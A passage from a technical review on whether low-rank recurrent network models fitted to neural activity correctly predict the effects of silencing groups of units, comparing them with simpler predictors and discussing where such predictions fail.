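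Clustering the full-rank network's own input weights would probably have missed the groups. When Valente and colleagues plotted its input weights from the two cues, the units that formed separate groups in the fitted model were mixed together. A likely reason is that a unit in the full-rank network receives the cue both directly and through other units, while a rank-one model has only one recurrent direction, so its input loadings must account for most of the cue's effect. The fitted loadings then describe the cue's total influence on each unit, which determines the unit's gain.

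The main weakness is that Valente and colleagues describe the silencing test for only one network. They fitted models to many full-rank networks with different training settings and random starts, and found similar quality of fit. At the 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. With twenty successes in twenty networks, that lower limit would be 86%. Testing more networks matters here because Dubreuil and colleagues found that a different training setting can produce a different grouping.

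The main text also lacks a comparison with random groups of the same size. The opposite effects of the two groups remove much of the need for one, since silencing random groups should hurt both contexts about equally, but a random control would show how much of the performance loss comes from the number of units silenced. The main text doesn't report silencing the third group either, which would have tested a prediction of little or no damage. Further tests should be easy to run, because Valente and colleagues have released their code, and Dubreuil and colleagues have released their trained networks.

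Langdon and Engel (2022) ran a related test with a different kind of model. In *Latent circuit inference*, they fitted a small circuit of interacting task variables to the activity of networks trained on a context-dependent decision task. In the fitted circuit, inhibition suppresses the representation of the irrelevant signal. Langdon and Engel then disturbed the trained networks' activity in patterns derived from this mechanism and confirmed the expected effects on behaviour.

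This supports the strategy of fitting a small model to activity and testing it by intervention. It is weaker evidence for predictions about subpopulations, because a patterned disturbance shifts the activity of many units along one direction, whereas silencing removes a chosen group. The mechanism also seems different from the gain changes that Valente and colleagues found. The two accounts could describe different solutions to the task, or the same solution in different terms, since saturating the units that relay a signal also suppresses it.

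### Models of monkey recordings

Valente and colleagues also silenced units in the rank-one models they had fitted to neural activity from the frontal cortex of two macaques. The neurons came from the frontal eye field, an area involved in eye movements. The fitted loadings were far from Gaussian. Their excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are and is zero for a Gaussian, ranged from 4.9 to 62.7.

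A clustering algorithm divided the neurons into those with large loadings and those with small ones. Silencing all the neurons with small loadings did not significantly affect the model's performance, although they made up most of the population:

| Animal | Neurons in the model | Silenced without significant loss | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 727 | 570 (78%) | 157 |
| F | 574 | 389 (68%) | 185 |

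Silencing a random 78% of the units in a rank-one network should usually impair it severely, but with heavy-tailed loadings a minority of units can supply most of the overlap. Suppose the 157 remaining neurons in animal A had loadings five times as large as those of the 570 silenced neurons, with the same correlation between $m$ and $n$. Each remaining neuron would contribute 25 times as much to the overlap as a silenced one, and the silenced neurons together would supply only about 13% of it. If the loadings were three times as large, the silenced neurons' share would be 29%.

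This is a weak test because a group with small loadings contributes little to the couplings almost by definition, so silencing it in the model was almost bound to have little effect. Valente and colleagues did not silence any neurons in the animals, so the result remains a prediction about the brain.

The prediction would also be difficult to test. The model connects neurons that the experimenters recorded at different times and that may not be connected in the brain. The recorded neurons are a small sample of those in the area, so silencing 570 of them would leave most of the circuit working whether or not the model is right. A practical test would need a way to identify the neurons with small loadings across the whole area. The model also assumes that the recorded area itself generates the choice. If the choice arrives from elsewhere, the loadings may describe neurons that follow the decision,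 and silencing those with large loadings might do less harm than the model implies.

### Predictions and outcomes

The tests differ in whether the silenced network was separate from the model, how many networks they covered and whether they included random groups.

| Test | Prediction | Outcome | Strength of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubreuil and colleagues, four-group network | Three groups control one coupling each; the fourth has no role | Each group silenced separately; three work in the task and the fourth is not involved | Limited: one network, which also supplied the groups |
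| Dubreuil and colleagues, multisensory task | Context-selective units matter no more than random ones | Similar loss of performance for both | Moderate: random control, but one network |
| Valente and colleagues, full-rank network | Each of two groups is necessary in one context only | Confirmed for both groups | Strict prediction in a separate network, but only one network and no random control in the main text |
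| Langdon and Engel, latent circuit | Patterned disturbances change behaviour as the fitted circuit implies | Confirmed in trained networks | Indirect: a different model, and no silencing of subpopulations |
| Valente and colleagues, monkey recordings | Most recorded neurons, those with small loadings, are dispensable | No significant loss in the fitted models | Weak: never tested in the animals |
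| *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* | Fast rhythms depend on units with short time constants | Clamping the fastest 10% abolished beta and gamma | Good controls and 20 networks, but no low-rank model |

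## Whether simpler predictors do as well

A low-rank model is worth fitting only if it predicts the effects of silencing better than simpler measures. An experimenter could instead rank the units by how strongly they respond or how much training changed their weights, or group them by the task variable they follow or by their activity across tasks.

Most of these measures are based on a unit's activity, which reflects the input it receives. They can mispredict the effect of silencing the unit because silencing removes its output, which depends on its $n$ loading and readout weight. Silencing two units with identical activity can therefore have very different effects if one has an $n$ loading of 3 and the other has a loading of 0.

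LINT is also fitted to activity, and it recovers individual entries of $n$ poorly. But unlike a ranking by activity, the fitted model has to generate the recorded activity through its own feedback, which constrains the average of $n$ within a large group.

### Response strength

The spiking networks in *Contributions of cortical neuron firing patterns, synaptic connectivity, and plasticity* had 1,000 units and learned to respond to one target stimulus and ignore six others. The study measured how far each unit's firing rate moved from its baseline during the stimulus and during the choice, then scored the unit by the square root of the sum of the two squared changes. For example, a unit with a baseline of 14 spikes per second that fires at 17 during the stimulus and 10 during the choice scores $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$.

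The experiment silenced units from either end of this ranking, among the 600 excitatory units that project to the readout. It scored the networks by $d'$, which measures how well they separate targets from non-targets and is zero at chance. The table gives the change in $d'$:

| Connections disabled | Share of output units | Least responsive units | Most responsive units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout and recurrent | 10% | −1.58 | −0.92 |
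| Readout and recurrent | 50% | −2.27 | −2.61 |
| Readout only | 10% | −1.24 | −0.57 |
| Recurrent only | 10% | −0.74 | −0.43 |
| Recurrent only | 50% | −1.7 | −1.5 |

The recurrent tests used 15 networks, and the other tests used 24. Silencing the 60 least responsive units hurt more than silencing the 60 most responsive, the opposite of what a ranking by response strength would predict. At 50%, the difference reversed slightly (p = 0.042).

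The difference in accuracy between silencing the least responsive tenth of units and the most responsive tenth is modest. An intact $d'$ of 4.5, typical of these networks, corresponds to about 99% accuracy if the network misses targets as often as it responds to non-targets. Silencing the least responsive units would lower this to about 93%, and silencing the most responsive to about 96%.

Differences in the units' connections help to explain the result. The less responsive units sent stronger recurrent connections and fired slightly faster (a median of 16.1 spikes per second against 14.3), while the responsive units had larger readout weights. When the experiment disabled only the readout connections, the responsive units mattered more once it included more than 20% of the units.

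Part of the damage may come from the method of silencing, which replaced recurrent output with noise but removed readout output. Removing a steady output shifts the readout's baseline, and with half the units silenced, this shift was larger for the less responsive units (0.47 against −0.25). Holding the readout contribution at its average would show how much of the loss comes from the shift. The shift can't explain all of the loss, because the less responsive units also mattered more in the recurrent tests, which preserved the average rate.

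Response strength did not predict the kind of error either. With half the units silenced, the balance between missed targets and false responses did not differ significantly for either group. The study did not fit a low-rank model, which would treat the readout and recurrent routes separately, so it does not show whether such a model would have ranked the groups correctly.

### Selectivity

In the multisensory control by Dubreuil and colleagues, silencing context-selective units did about as much harm as silencing random ones. This is direct evidence against using selectivity alone to predict the effects of silencing.

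Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, found a similar problem with patterns of activity across a whole network. They trained a linear decoder, a weighted sum of the units' activity, to estimate the strength of the motion signal in a network performing the context-dependent decision task. The decoder's output showed that motion was represented equally strongly in both contexts, even though it was irrelevant to the correct choice in one of them. But pushing the activity along the direction defined by the decoder's weights had little effect on the network's choices.

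They also fitted their own reduced model, the latent circuit, to the same network. The motion signal along the model's motion direction was suppressed when motion was irrelevant, and pushing activity along that direction shifted choices as extra rightward motion would. Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly comparing selectivity with a fitted model. The results favour the fitted model, although the test involved stimulating a direction rather than silencing a group of units.

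### Weight change

If training changed some units' connections much more than others', those units might do most of the work. Kuroki and Isomura (2018), in *Task-Related Synaptic Changes Localized to Small Neuronal Population*, tested this in four kinds of network trained on the context-dependent task. For each unit $i$, they averaged the absolute change in its incoming recurrent weights:

$$\bar W_i^{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left|W_{ij}^{\text{last}} - W_{ij}^{\text{init}}\right|$$

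In all four models, a few units had much larger changes than the rest. Kuroki and Isomura then silenced the units in steps of ten, with the largest changes first, the smallest first, or in shuffled order. They set the silenced outputs to a constant in the first model and to zero in the other three.

| Model | Networks | Did high-change units matter more? | Variance due to order ÷ variance due to number silenced |
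|---|---|---|---|
| HF: 100 units, supervised training | 11 | Yes | 1.5 |
| pycog: 150 excitatory and inhibitory units, supervised training | 11 | Yes | 1.3 |
| pyrl: 100 gated units, trained by reward | 20 | Yes | 0.01 |
| rHebb: 200 units, reward-modulated Hebbian learning | 20 | No significant difference | 0.01 |

The last column, derived from the F statistics that Kuroki and Isomura report, makes the result look less uniform than the count of three successes out of four does. In the first two models, the order of silencing accounted for more of the variation in accuracy than the number of units silenced did. In the reward-trained pyrl model, the effect of order was statistically significant but only about a hundredth the size of the effect of number. The ratio somewhat understates the importance of order, because order cannot make much difference once nearly all the units are silent.

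Changes in input weights are also a confound. In the three models where weight change had an effect, units with large changes in their recurrent weights tended to have large changes in their input weights too. Kuroki and Isomura suggest that stronger inputs may partly explain why these units mattered. The rHebb model could not change its input weights, which fits this explanation, but it also used a different learning rule.

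Averaging the incoming changes ignores a unit's outgoing connections. If the learned change has rank one, a unit's average incoming change is proportional to the size of its $m$ loading and does not depend on its own $n$ loading. Suppose training had started from zero weights and produced the earlier three-unit network, with $m = (1, 2, -1)$ and $n = (3, 0, 3)$. The average incoming changes would be 0.67, 1.33 and 0.67, so the second unit would rank first, although it sends nothing to the others.

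The outgoing changes are just as easy to calculate, and for a rank-one change their average for each unit is proportional to $|n_i|$. Multiplying the average incoming and outgoing changes gives a score proportional to $|m_i n_i|$, the size of the unit's contribution to the overlap. This score would take very little computation and would rank the second unit last. It would still leave out the gain, the readout and the sign of the contribution, and Kuroki and Isomura did not test it. They also measured only overall accuracy, so their results don't show whether weight change could predict a failure in one context.

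### Clusters of activity across tasks

Clustering units by their activity is the strongest of the simpler predictors, because it predicts which tasks should fail. The method measures how much each unit's response varies across stimuli in each task, scales the values so that every unit's maximum is 1, and groups units with similar profiles. It predicts that silencing a cluster will damage performance on the tasks in which its units' responses vary most.

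Early experiments used networks of 256 units trained on 20 related tasks. Silencing a cluster of units in one network impaired performance on tasks that shared a computation, but not on others. One cluster, for example, specialised in tasks that require a response in the direction opposite to the stimulus.

The same network performed two context-dependent decision tasks, one for each signal. Comparing each unit's variance in the two tasks identified one group active mainly in the first task, one active mainly in the second and one active in both. Silencing the first group abolished performance on the first task and left the other tasks intact. Silencing the shared group impaired all the decision tasks. The variance comparison therefore found groups whose silencing caused the kind of selective damage that LINT predicted in its silencing test, and it did so without a fitted model.

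The calculations in case 2 suggest why the simpler method can work so well. Each group has an average gain of 0.8 in one context and 0.1 in the other. For small changes in input, the variance of a unit's output is proportional to the square of its gain, so the variances in the two contexts would be in the ratio 0.64 to 0.01. Their difference divided by their sum is 0.97, on a scale where 1 means the unit responds in only one context. If every unit had its group's average gain, an experimenter could separate the two groups almost perfectly from activity alone.

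Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, extended the method by dividing each task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response. They trained a network of 128 units on 15 tasks, clustered the units by their variance in each period, and set the output of selected clusters to zero for whole trials. They describe six examples:

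| Cluster silenced | Tasks damaged |
|---|---|
| Delayed response | Tasks with a response after a delay |
| Opposite response | Tasks requiring a response opposite to the stimulus |
| Signal 1 | Tasks that depend on the first signal |
| Signal 2 | Tasks that depend on the second signal |
| Category memory | Tasks that store a category |
| Continuous memory | Tasks that store a direction |

To find out why the damage was selective, Driscoll and colleagues also calculated the network's resting states in each task period, before and after silencing. In the intact network, a ring of resting states stores the direction of the stimulus, and during the response the ring rotates so that the readout can detect that direction. Silencing the delayed-response cluster barely changed the resting states during the stimulus but largely prevented the rotation, so the network could still process the stimulus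 but could not turn its memory into a response. Driscoll and colleagues thus used activity clusters to choose which units to silence, and a separate analysis of the dynamics to explain the failure.

Driscoll and colleagues used some judgement in choosing the clusters. They acknowledge that the threshold separating one cluster from the next is arbitrary, and they combined two adjacent clusters for each of the memory tests. The six lesions also come from one network. It would be useful to silence every cluster at several thresholds, including clusters for which the method predicts little damage.

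Other studies show how to learn more from such experiments. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* describes lesioning each cluster in a 256-neuron network and running the network with only one cluster active. The lesions test whether a cluster is necessary for a task, and the single-cluster runs test whether it is sufficient. A cluster's importance could differ considerably between two versions of the same task with different input signals. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, the scoring separates how many trials a silenced network completes from how many of those it gets right, which distinguishes a network that stops responding from one that makes bad choices.

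The method works less well in some types of network. In the 20-task experiments, most networks with non-saturating response functions had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or a version of tanh without negative values, had only two, the minimum the method allowed. Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings of computations in tanh networks, but these were spread over combinations of units, so silencing individual units could not isolate them. They attribute the clearer clusters in other networks to units having only positive outputs. This can't be the only factor, because the version of tanh without negative values also gave few clusters in the 20-task experiments.

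This limitation matters for the comparison because the low-rank silencing tests used tanh networks. But those networks learned a single task with two contexts, where changes in gain can still separate the units, as in case 2. The poor results in networks trained on many tasks therefore don't show that activity clusters would have failed in these single-task networks.

Clustering units by activity is more likely to fail when an essential group, such as population 0 in the auditory model, responds like an idle one. It would put the two groups together, whereas a low-rank model could separate them by the covariance between $m$ and $n$.

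### Latent circuits

The latent circuit is a rival reduced model, not a cheap ranking. Langdon and Engel (2025) give the full account of the method they introduced in 2022. The model describes the activity $y$ of all the units as a combination of a few nodes $x$, which interact and receive the task's inputs $u$:

$$y = Qx, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + f\left(w_{\text{rec}}\,x + w_{\text{in}}\,u\right)$$

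The function $f$ sets negative values to zero. Each column of $Q$ is the pattern of activity across the units for one node. The context-dependent task uses eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. The fit minimises the error in both the units' activity and the task output.

In a network of 50 units, the latent circuit explained 96% of the variance in activity on test data. Langdon and Engel then projected the network's connections, which the fit had not used, onto the eight patterns. The resulting matrix had a correlation of 0.89 with the fitted $w_{\text{rec}}$.

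They tested the mechanism by changing the connections between nodes. To change the connection from node $j$ to node $i$, they added a multiple of $q_i q_j^{\top}$ to the network's connection matrix, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the columns of $Q$ for those nodes. As predicted, weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes let colour influence choices when the network was supposed to judge motion, and weakening the connection from the red node to the right-choice node reduced right choices in the colour context.

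These predictions specify the kind of error in more detail than a ranking can, including which irrelevant signal takes over and which response becomes rarer. Langdon and Engel fitted latent circuits to 200 networks but describe the connection tests for only one. All three types of solution they found suppressed the irrelevant signal, and the best repeated fits to the same network agreed closely (average correlation 0.98).

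A latent circuit could in principle predict the effect of silencing units as well. If the only connections that matter are the ones it describes, silencing a group changes them approximately to

$$w_{\text{rec}}\,Q^{\top} P\, Q$$

where $P$ is a diagonal matrix with 0 for silenced units and 1 for the others. Each column of $Q$ has length one, so its squared entries add up to one. Suppose the silenced units hold 80% of this total for the colour nodes and 10% for every other node, and the products between different columns cancel. The connections from the colour nodes then fall to 20% of their strength and all others to 90%, so the network should fail mainly in the colour context. Langdon and Engel did not test this, and it could go wrong if silencing exposes connections outside the eight patterns, just as silencing can expose parts of $n$ that effective connectivity leaves out.

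### Cost, information and a direct comparison

The predictors differ both in what they require and in what they can predict:

| Predictor | Information required | Main cost | Kind of error predicted | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response strength | Activity and its baseline | One set of trials | None | Wrong order at 10%, nearly equal damage at 50% |
| Selectivity | Activity and task variables | One set of trials and a regression | Suggests the affected variable | No better than random in the multisensory control |
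| Weight change | Weights before and after training | A subtraction | None | Clear effect in two of four models, small in a third |
| Activity clusters | Activity in several tasks or contexts | Many trials and a clustering | Which tasks fail | Selective damage, but clusters are unclear in many tanh networks |
| Latent circuit | Activity, inputs and task outputs | Repeated model fits | Which signal or response the error involves | Confirmed by changing connections, not by silencing |
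| Low-rank model with LINT | Activity and inputs | Model fits at several ranks and a clustering | Accuracy for each combination of signals and context | Confirmed in one full-rank network |

Saving computation is a poor reason to choose a low-rank model for an artificial network. The LINT procedure makes 500 passes through 800 trials, or 400,000 simulated trials, and backpropagation adds more computation. Silencing one group and measuring the effect directly takes 800 simulated trials, so the experimenter could test 500 groups with the trials used for one fit, nearly enough to silence each of 512 units separately.

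Silencing a single unit may have too small an effect to measure, and there are too many possible groups to test them all, so a model is useful mainly for choosing which groups to test and for explaining the result. A model that reduces the number of experiments would be much more valuable in an animal, where each silencing experiment is expensive.

None of these studies has compared the predictors by silencing units in the same networks. A fair comparison could use 20 full-rank networks trained on the three-output auditory task, which needs a group whose gain does not change with context. Each method would identify its groups from the intact network and make its predictions before any units are silenced. All the groups would be the same size, and each network would also have 99 random groups for comparison. Methods that only rank units would predict which group does the most damage when silenced.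 The others would also predict the accuracy for each sound in each context.

The most informative test would silence groups on which the predictors disagree. The experimenter could choose two groups with the same response strength, weight change and variance across contexts, but different predicted effects on the latent variable. The simpler predictors would give equal damage from silencing either group, while the low-rank model would give more damage from one of them. If silencing that group does more damage in at least 15 of the 20 networks, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.04). If the damage is about equal, the low-rank model adds nothing to the prediction. Repeating the test in networks with non-saturating units, where activity clusters are clearest, would show whether any advantage depends on tanh.

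## Where the predictions fail

A low-rank model can reproduce a trained network's activity and perform the same task but still predict the wrong effect of silencing, because it was fitted only to the intact network.

### Equal fits, different effects of silencing

In an invented rank-one network of four units, $m = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ and the loadings on the only input are $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. Units 1 and 3 then have the activation $\kappa + v$, and units 2 and 4 have $\kappa - v$, where $v$ is the smoothed input. The table gives the recurrent drive on $\kappa$ for two versions of $n$, with $h$ standing for $\tanh(\kappa + v) + \tanh(\kappa - v)$:

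| Condition | n = (1, 1, 1, 1) | n = (2, 2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | h/2 | h/2 |
| Units 3 and 4 silenced | h/4 | h/2 |
| Units 1 and 3 silenced | tanh(κ − v)/2 | tanh(κ − v)/2 |

The two versions produce identical activity for every input, so no one can tell them apart from recordings of the intact network. But silencing units 3 and 4 halves the drive in the first version and leaves it unchanged in the second. If the entries of $n$ were all 1.5 times as large, both versions would have an overlap of 1.5 and could store a choice. Silencing units 3 and 4 would then reduce the first version's overlap to 0.75, so it could no longer store a choice, while the second version still could.

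Fitting by gradient descent does not resolve the ambiguity. Once the fit gives units 1 and 3 the same loadings on $m$ and the input, they have the same activity, so each step changes their entries in $n$ by the same amount. The difference between the two entries then stays fixed and may be left over from the random starting values.

In a large network, such differences matter less if they are unrelated to the choice of units to silence. Suppose two models of a 512-unit network both have an overlap of 1.5 and $m$ loadings with a variance of 1, but their entries in $n$ differ by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 2. When the experimenter silences a random half of the units, the models' predictions of the lost overlap will typically differ by only 0.04, or 6% of the average loss of 0.75. For a group of eight units, the difference is about half the average loss.

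A larger network does not help if the differences are systematic. For example, 128 copies of the four-unit example can be joined into one network of 512 units. Silencing the third and fourth units of every copy still halves the drive under one version of $n$ and leaves it unchanged under the other.

The silencing test by Valente and colleagues partly answers this problem. They chose groups by the units' fitted loadings on the context cues, which a fit can recover because they affect activity. The equivalent in the four-unit example is to silence units 1 and 3, the only units with a positive input loading, and the two versions then agree. Kim and colleagues' analysis explains why. In a large network, activity constrains the average of $n$ among units with the same other loadings. A fitted model should therefore predict the effect of silencing all such units together, but not the effect of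 silencing half of them, chosen by some property that is not evident from their activity.

*Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) calls inferring connectivity from function ill-posed, because a small set of overlaps fully determines a low-rank network's dynamics. It proposes observing how a network learns, since learning can depend on structure that activity doesn't reveal. In the four-unit example, if gradient ascent on $m$ and $n$ increased their overlap, the initial rate of increase would be proportional to the sum of the squared entries in both vectors. That sum is 8 for the first version and 12 for the second, so the second network's overlap would initially grow 1.5 times as fast.

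Other kinds of model have the same weakness. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) trained models on the current and voltage of the Hodgkin–Huxley model of a single neuron, and argues that recovering the Hodgkin–Huxley model's hidden states does not guarantee that a trained model has the right mechanism.

An experimenter can look for the problem by fitting several models from different random starts and silencing the same units in each. If equally good fits predict different effects, the activity does not determine the prediction. The starting values of $n$ should be large and varied, because fits that all start near zero tend to spread the drive evenly over units with the same activity, so they could all make the same wrong prediction.

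In an artificial network, a better remedy is to use the connection weights, which LINT ignores. Projecting the network's connection matrix onto the fitted $m$ gives an estimate of each unit's entry in $n$:

$$\hat n_j = \frac{N \sum_i m_i J_{ij}}{\sum_i m_i^2}$$

For the four-unit networks, this recovers both versions of $n$ exactly. In a full-rank network, it captures only the connections that drive activity along $m$.

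Even incomplete information about the wiring can help. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compared two models of a population of neurons in a simulated zebrafish circuit that depends on input from another population. An unconstrained model largely missed this input and relied instead on spurious recurrent activity within the receiving population. A second model, which was given a list of the possible connections but not their strengths, recovered the sign and relative size of the true interactions.

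### High-rank connectivity

The successful silencing tests of low-rank models used tasks with a few discrete answers. A task that requires precise, continuous estimates may depend on many weak connectivity terms that a low-rank model leaves out. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, by Ian Hawes and Matthew Nolan, examines such a task. An agent moves along a track 200 units long and must stop in a reward zone between positions 95 and 105. At each step it stops or moves forward at a random speed. On half the trials a cue marks the reward zone, and on the others the agent must estimate its own position by adding up its speed over time.

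Hawes and Nolan's main network had 512 units and learned by reinforcement. Its activity looked low-dimensional, and two components were enough to decode the agent's location accurately. They then truncated the trained weight matrix to its largest singular-value terms. With five terms, the agent still obtained more than 75% of the rewards, but it needed at least 224 to obtain more than 99%. When they halved the speeds, a network with 128 terms no longer obtained any rewards on uncued trials.

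The weaker terms correct errors. A sudden change in speed causes an error in the network's estimate of location, which the full network corrects on the next step. When Hawes and Nolan reduced the network to its two leading terms just before that step, the error remained. Each weak term contributes little to the correction, but removing their combined input to either leading term reduced uncued reward to zero at half speed.

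A model fitted to activity could miss components that affect performance but account for little of the variance. The sixth principal component explained only 4.1% of the variance in activity, yet holding it at zero reduced performance on uncued trials by 93%. LINT minimises squared error, so omitting this component would barely lower its $R^2$.

A low-rank model that leaves out the corrections could underestimate the damage from silencing if the silenced units supply corrections, or overestimate it if the remaining units can correct the resulting error.

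Hawes and Nolan also tested how much individual units matter. They removed each unit's recurrent output in turn, left its connection to the readout intact, and measured how far the most likely stopping point moved. They also ranked the units by how closely their activity followed location, silenced successive blocks of eight (1.6% of the network), and compared the agent's first stops with those after silencing random blocks. Manipulating under 2% of the units shifted the stopping point predictably when Hawes and Nolan chose the units by their individual effects, but groups chosen by their contribution to the main components of activity had to be larger. Units with similar activity could differ markedly in their effects on behaviour.

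This is only indirect evidence against low-rank predictions. Hawes and Nolan compared the full network with truncated versions of itself, rather than fitting a low-rank model and using it to predict the effects of silencing. Truncation can need a much higher rank than LINT to match the same activity. Choosing units by their measured effects requires silencing them first, so it is not an alternative way to predict those effects.

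An experimenter can detect missing high-rank structure before silencing anything by running the model and the network on inputs left out of the fit, such as halved speeds. If the network still performs well and the model does not, the model lacks something the network uses. The experimenter can correct this by fitting the model to more varied inputs and raising the rank until the predicted effects of silencing stop changing, even if $R^2$ levelled off at a lower rank.

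The score should also measure precision. In a two-dimensional maze, Hawes and Nolan found that rank 64 was enough to earn the maximum reward, but the agent navigated much less efficiently than with the full network. A model that passes a success-or-failure test may still be too simple to predict a loss of precision.

### Several solutions to one task

A prediction that is correct for one trained network may be wrong for another that performs the task equally well. Pagan and colleagues, in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2025), trained many rats to select and accumulate evidence according to context. Under assumptions supported by monkey and rat data, they showed mathematically that this computation has three possible dynamical solutions and that every network performing the task uses some combination of them. Their neural and behavioural analyses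 showed substantial differences between the rats, although all performed well.

Two networks can respond almost identically to slowly changing signals but differ in how silencing affects them. Suppose the first works as in case 2 of the calculations, where the cue saturates the group that relays the irrelevant signal. Silencing the group that relays signal A then causes failure only in context A. In the second network, both signals enter through a single group whose gain never changes, and each drives its own latent variable with a coupling of 1. The cue sets how strongly each latent variable drives the choice, at 0.8 for the relevant signal and 0.1 for the irrelevant one. Silencing the entry group in this network causes failure in both contexts.

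Averaging over networks can hide this difference. If ten networks fall to 50% accuracy in context A and stay at 95% in context B, and ten others fall to 50% in both, the average is 50% in context A and 72.5% in context B, although none of the twenty networks has 72.5% accuracy in context B.

Pagan and colleagues' result is about how the dynamics select evidence, not which units an experimenter can silence. Networks with the same dynamical solution may still divide the computation differently among their units, as in Dubreuil and colleagues' four-group network.

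A rank-one model is particularly likely to mislead because it can switch contexts only by changing how strongly the signals drive it. If the real network changes its recurrent dynamics instead, a higher-rank model should fit better, and the gains of the real units should not show the context-dependent changes that the rank-one model predicts. A claim about the task in general would require fitting a separate model and running a silencing test for each of many networks, then counting how often each pattern of damage occurs.

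### Unrecorded units and unknown inputs

Models of brain recordings usually cover only a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit. A model can match the activity of those neurons and still have the wrong mechanism. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with two simulated networks that add up an input over time. The first was a line attractor, which has a continuous line of resting states and keeps the running total by feeding it back to itself. The second was a feedforward chain, which passes the signal from stage to stage and has no self-sustaining activity.

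Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each of two networks, one of which was a chain, and fitted a linear model with five latent variables to each recording. The fits were excellent, but both models were line attractors, with a slowest time constant more than 64 times the next one. The chain had no such slow direction. A model with few units or latent variables cannot contain a long chain, so it can reproduce a long memory only through strong feedback.

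Silencing a unit affects a delay chain and a line attractor differently. In a chain of 100 units that each delay the signal by about $\tau$, silencing the tenth unit cuts the memory to about $10\tau$, while silencing the ninetieth leaves most of it. In a line attractor that spreads its feedback evenly over 100 units, silencing any one unit lowers the recurrence from 1 to 0.99. A model that represented the chain as a line attractor would therefore wrongly predict that silencing the tenth or the ninetieth unit has the same effect.

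Predictions can also fail when the network itself is low-rank. When Qian and colleagues fitted models to part of a nonlinear low-rank network, the models could have stable states or sustained oscillations that the original lacked. This happened when the network's connection matrix was non-normal, which at rank one means that $m$ and $n$ point in different directions. Adding hidden units to the model for the unrecorded ones did not fix the problem. When the connection matrix was symmetric, however, a model fitted to 5% of the neurons could correctly identify a line attractor.

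These results limit what can be concluded from the good rank-one fits that Valente and colleagues obtained with 1% of a network's units. Such a fit may recover the latent variable without showing how the full network sustains it. Qian and colleagues did not test LINT on the context-dependent decision task, so it is unclear how often LINT's silencing predictions would fail for this reason.

Unknown inputs cause a similar ambiguity. Suppose an experimenter observes that a latent variable stays at 1. Three combinations of recurrence and outside input could explain this, and each gives a different result if silencing a random half of the units halves the recurrence:

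| Recurrence | Constant outside input | κ before silencing | κ after silencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | decays to 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) addresses this difficulty with simulated data from networks whose tasks, inputs and dynamics are known. Versteeg and colleagues score each model on how well it reproduces activity, whether it invents features that the simulated network lacks, and how accurately it infers the inputs. A model that has to infer its own inputs can reproduce the activity without learning any internal dynamics. They also note that models with invented features often reproduce activity better than models without them, so the model with the best fit can have the wrong mechanism.

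With an artificial network, an experimenter can avoid both problems by recording every unit and every input. In a brain, one option is to record different neurons in different sessions. *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (2026) describes a method for inferring connections from covariances by recording one subset of neurons in each session and stimulating another. Experimenters can measure the covariance of two neurons directly only if they record both in the same session. With 512 neurons in 16 blocks of 32, covering every pair would take 120 sessions of two blocks each.

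Another option is to fit the model to data that include interventions. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which such data determine the latent variables up to a linear recombination and a shift. In recordings from electrodes inside the human brain, the method leaves out the channels under stimulation because saturation would distort their signal. It then also needs data without active intervention for every set of remaining channels. Fitting to interventions could help identify the latent dynamics, but predicting the effect of silencing also requires knowing how much feedback each neuron supplies.

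### Activity outside the fitted range

Silencing can move the remaining units into a range of activity that the model was not fitted to reproduce. In the three-state network that Beiran and colleagues designed, silencing the group with negative covariance moved the stored states from about ±6.5 to ±11. A model fitted only to the intact network would have to extrapolate to predict the new states.

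Extrapolation is risky because a saturated unit's output is a poor guide to its input. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 in the real network and 4 in the fitted model. Its outputs are 0.995 and 0.999, so the error barely affects LINT's loss, which compares outputs. If silencing other units halves this unit's input, its activation falls to 1.5 in the network and 2 in the model. The gains are then 0.18 and 0.07, so the model underestimates the unit's influence by more than half.

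In a full-rank network, silencing can also produce activity along directions that the low-rank model lacks. Two groups may drive activity in opposite ways along such a direction, keeping it near zero in the intact network. When one group is silenced, the other can then drive activity away from zero.

Hawes and Nolan checked for abnormal activity after holding the sixth principal component at zero. The network's trajectory stayed within its normal region, and individual units' firing rates within their original range. They concluded that performance did not fall simply because the network had been driven into an abnormal state. For comparison, they increased all the recurrent weights by 10%, which reduced reward to 12.8% and pushed activity far outside the normal region.

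The same kind of check can be applied to a silencing prediction:

1. Record each unit's activation in the intact network and find its 1st and 99th percentiles.
2. Silence the group and measure how often the remaining units fall outside these limits. In the intact network this happens 2% of the time, by definition.
3. Measure how much of the variance in activity lies outside the space spanned by the $m$ vectors and input vectors, before and after silencing.
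4. Compare the average gain of each remaining subpopulation with the gain that the silenced model predicts.

A large increase in step 2 is a warning, but the prediction may still be right if the gains in step 4 match. An increase in step 3 is more serious, because the low-rank model cannot represent that activity.

Silencing units gradually can also help. The experimenter multiplies the group's output by 0.8, then 0.6, and so on down to zero. If the prediction is accurate at first and fails only when activity leaves its normal range, the model probably describes the intact network correctly but does not extrapolate well. Hawes and Nolan similarly scaled the output of selected units by 0.3 or 2.25.

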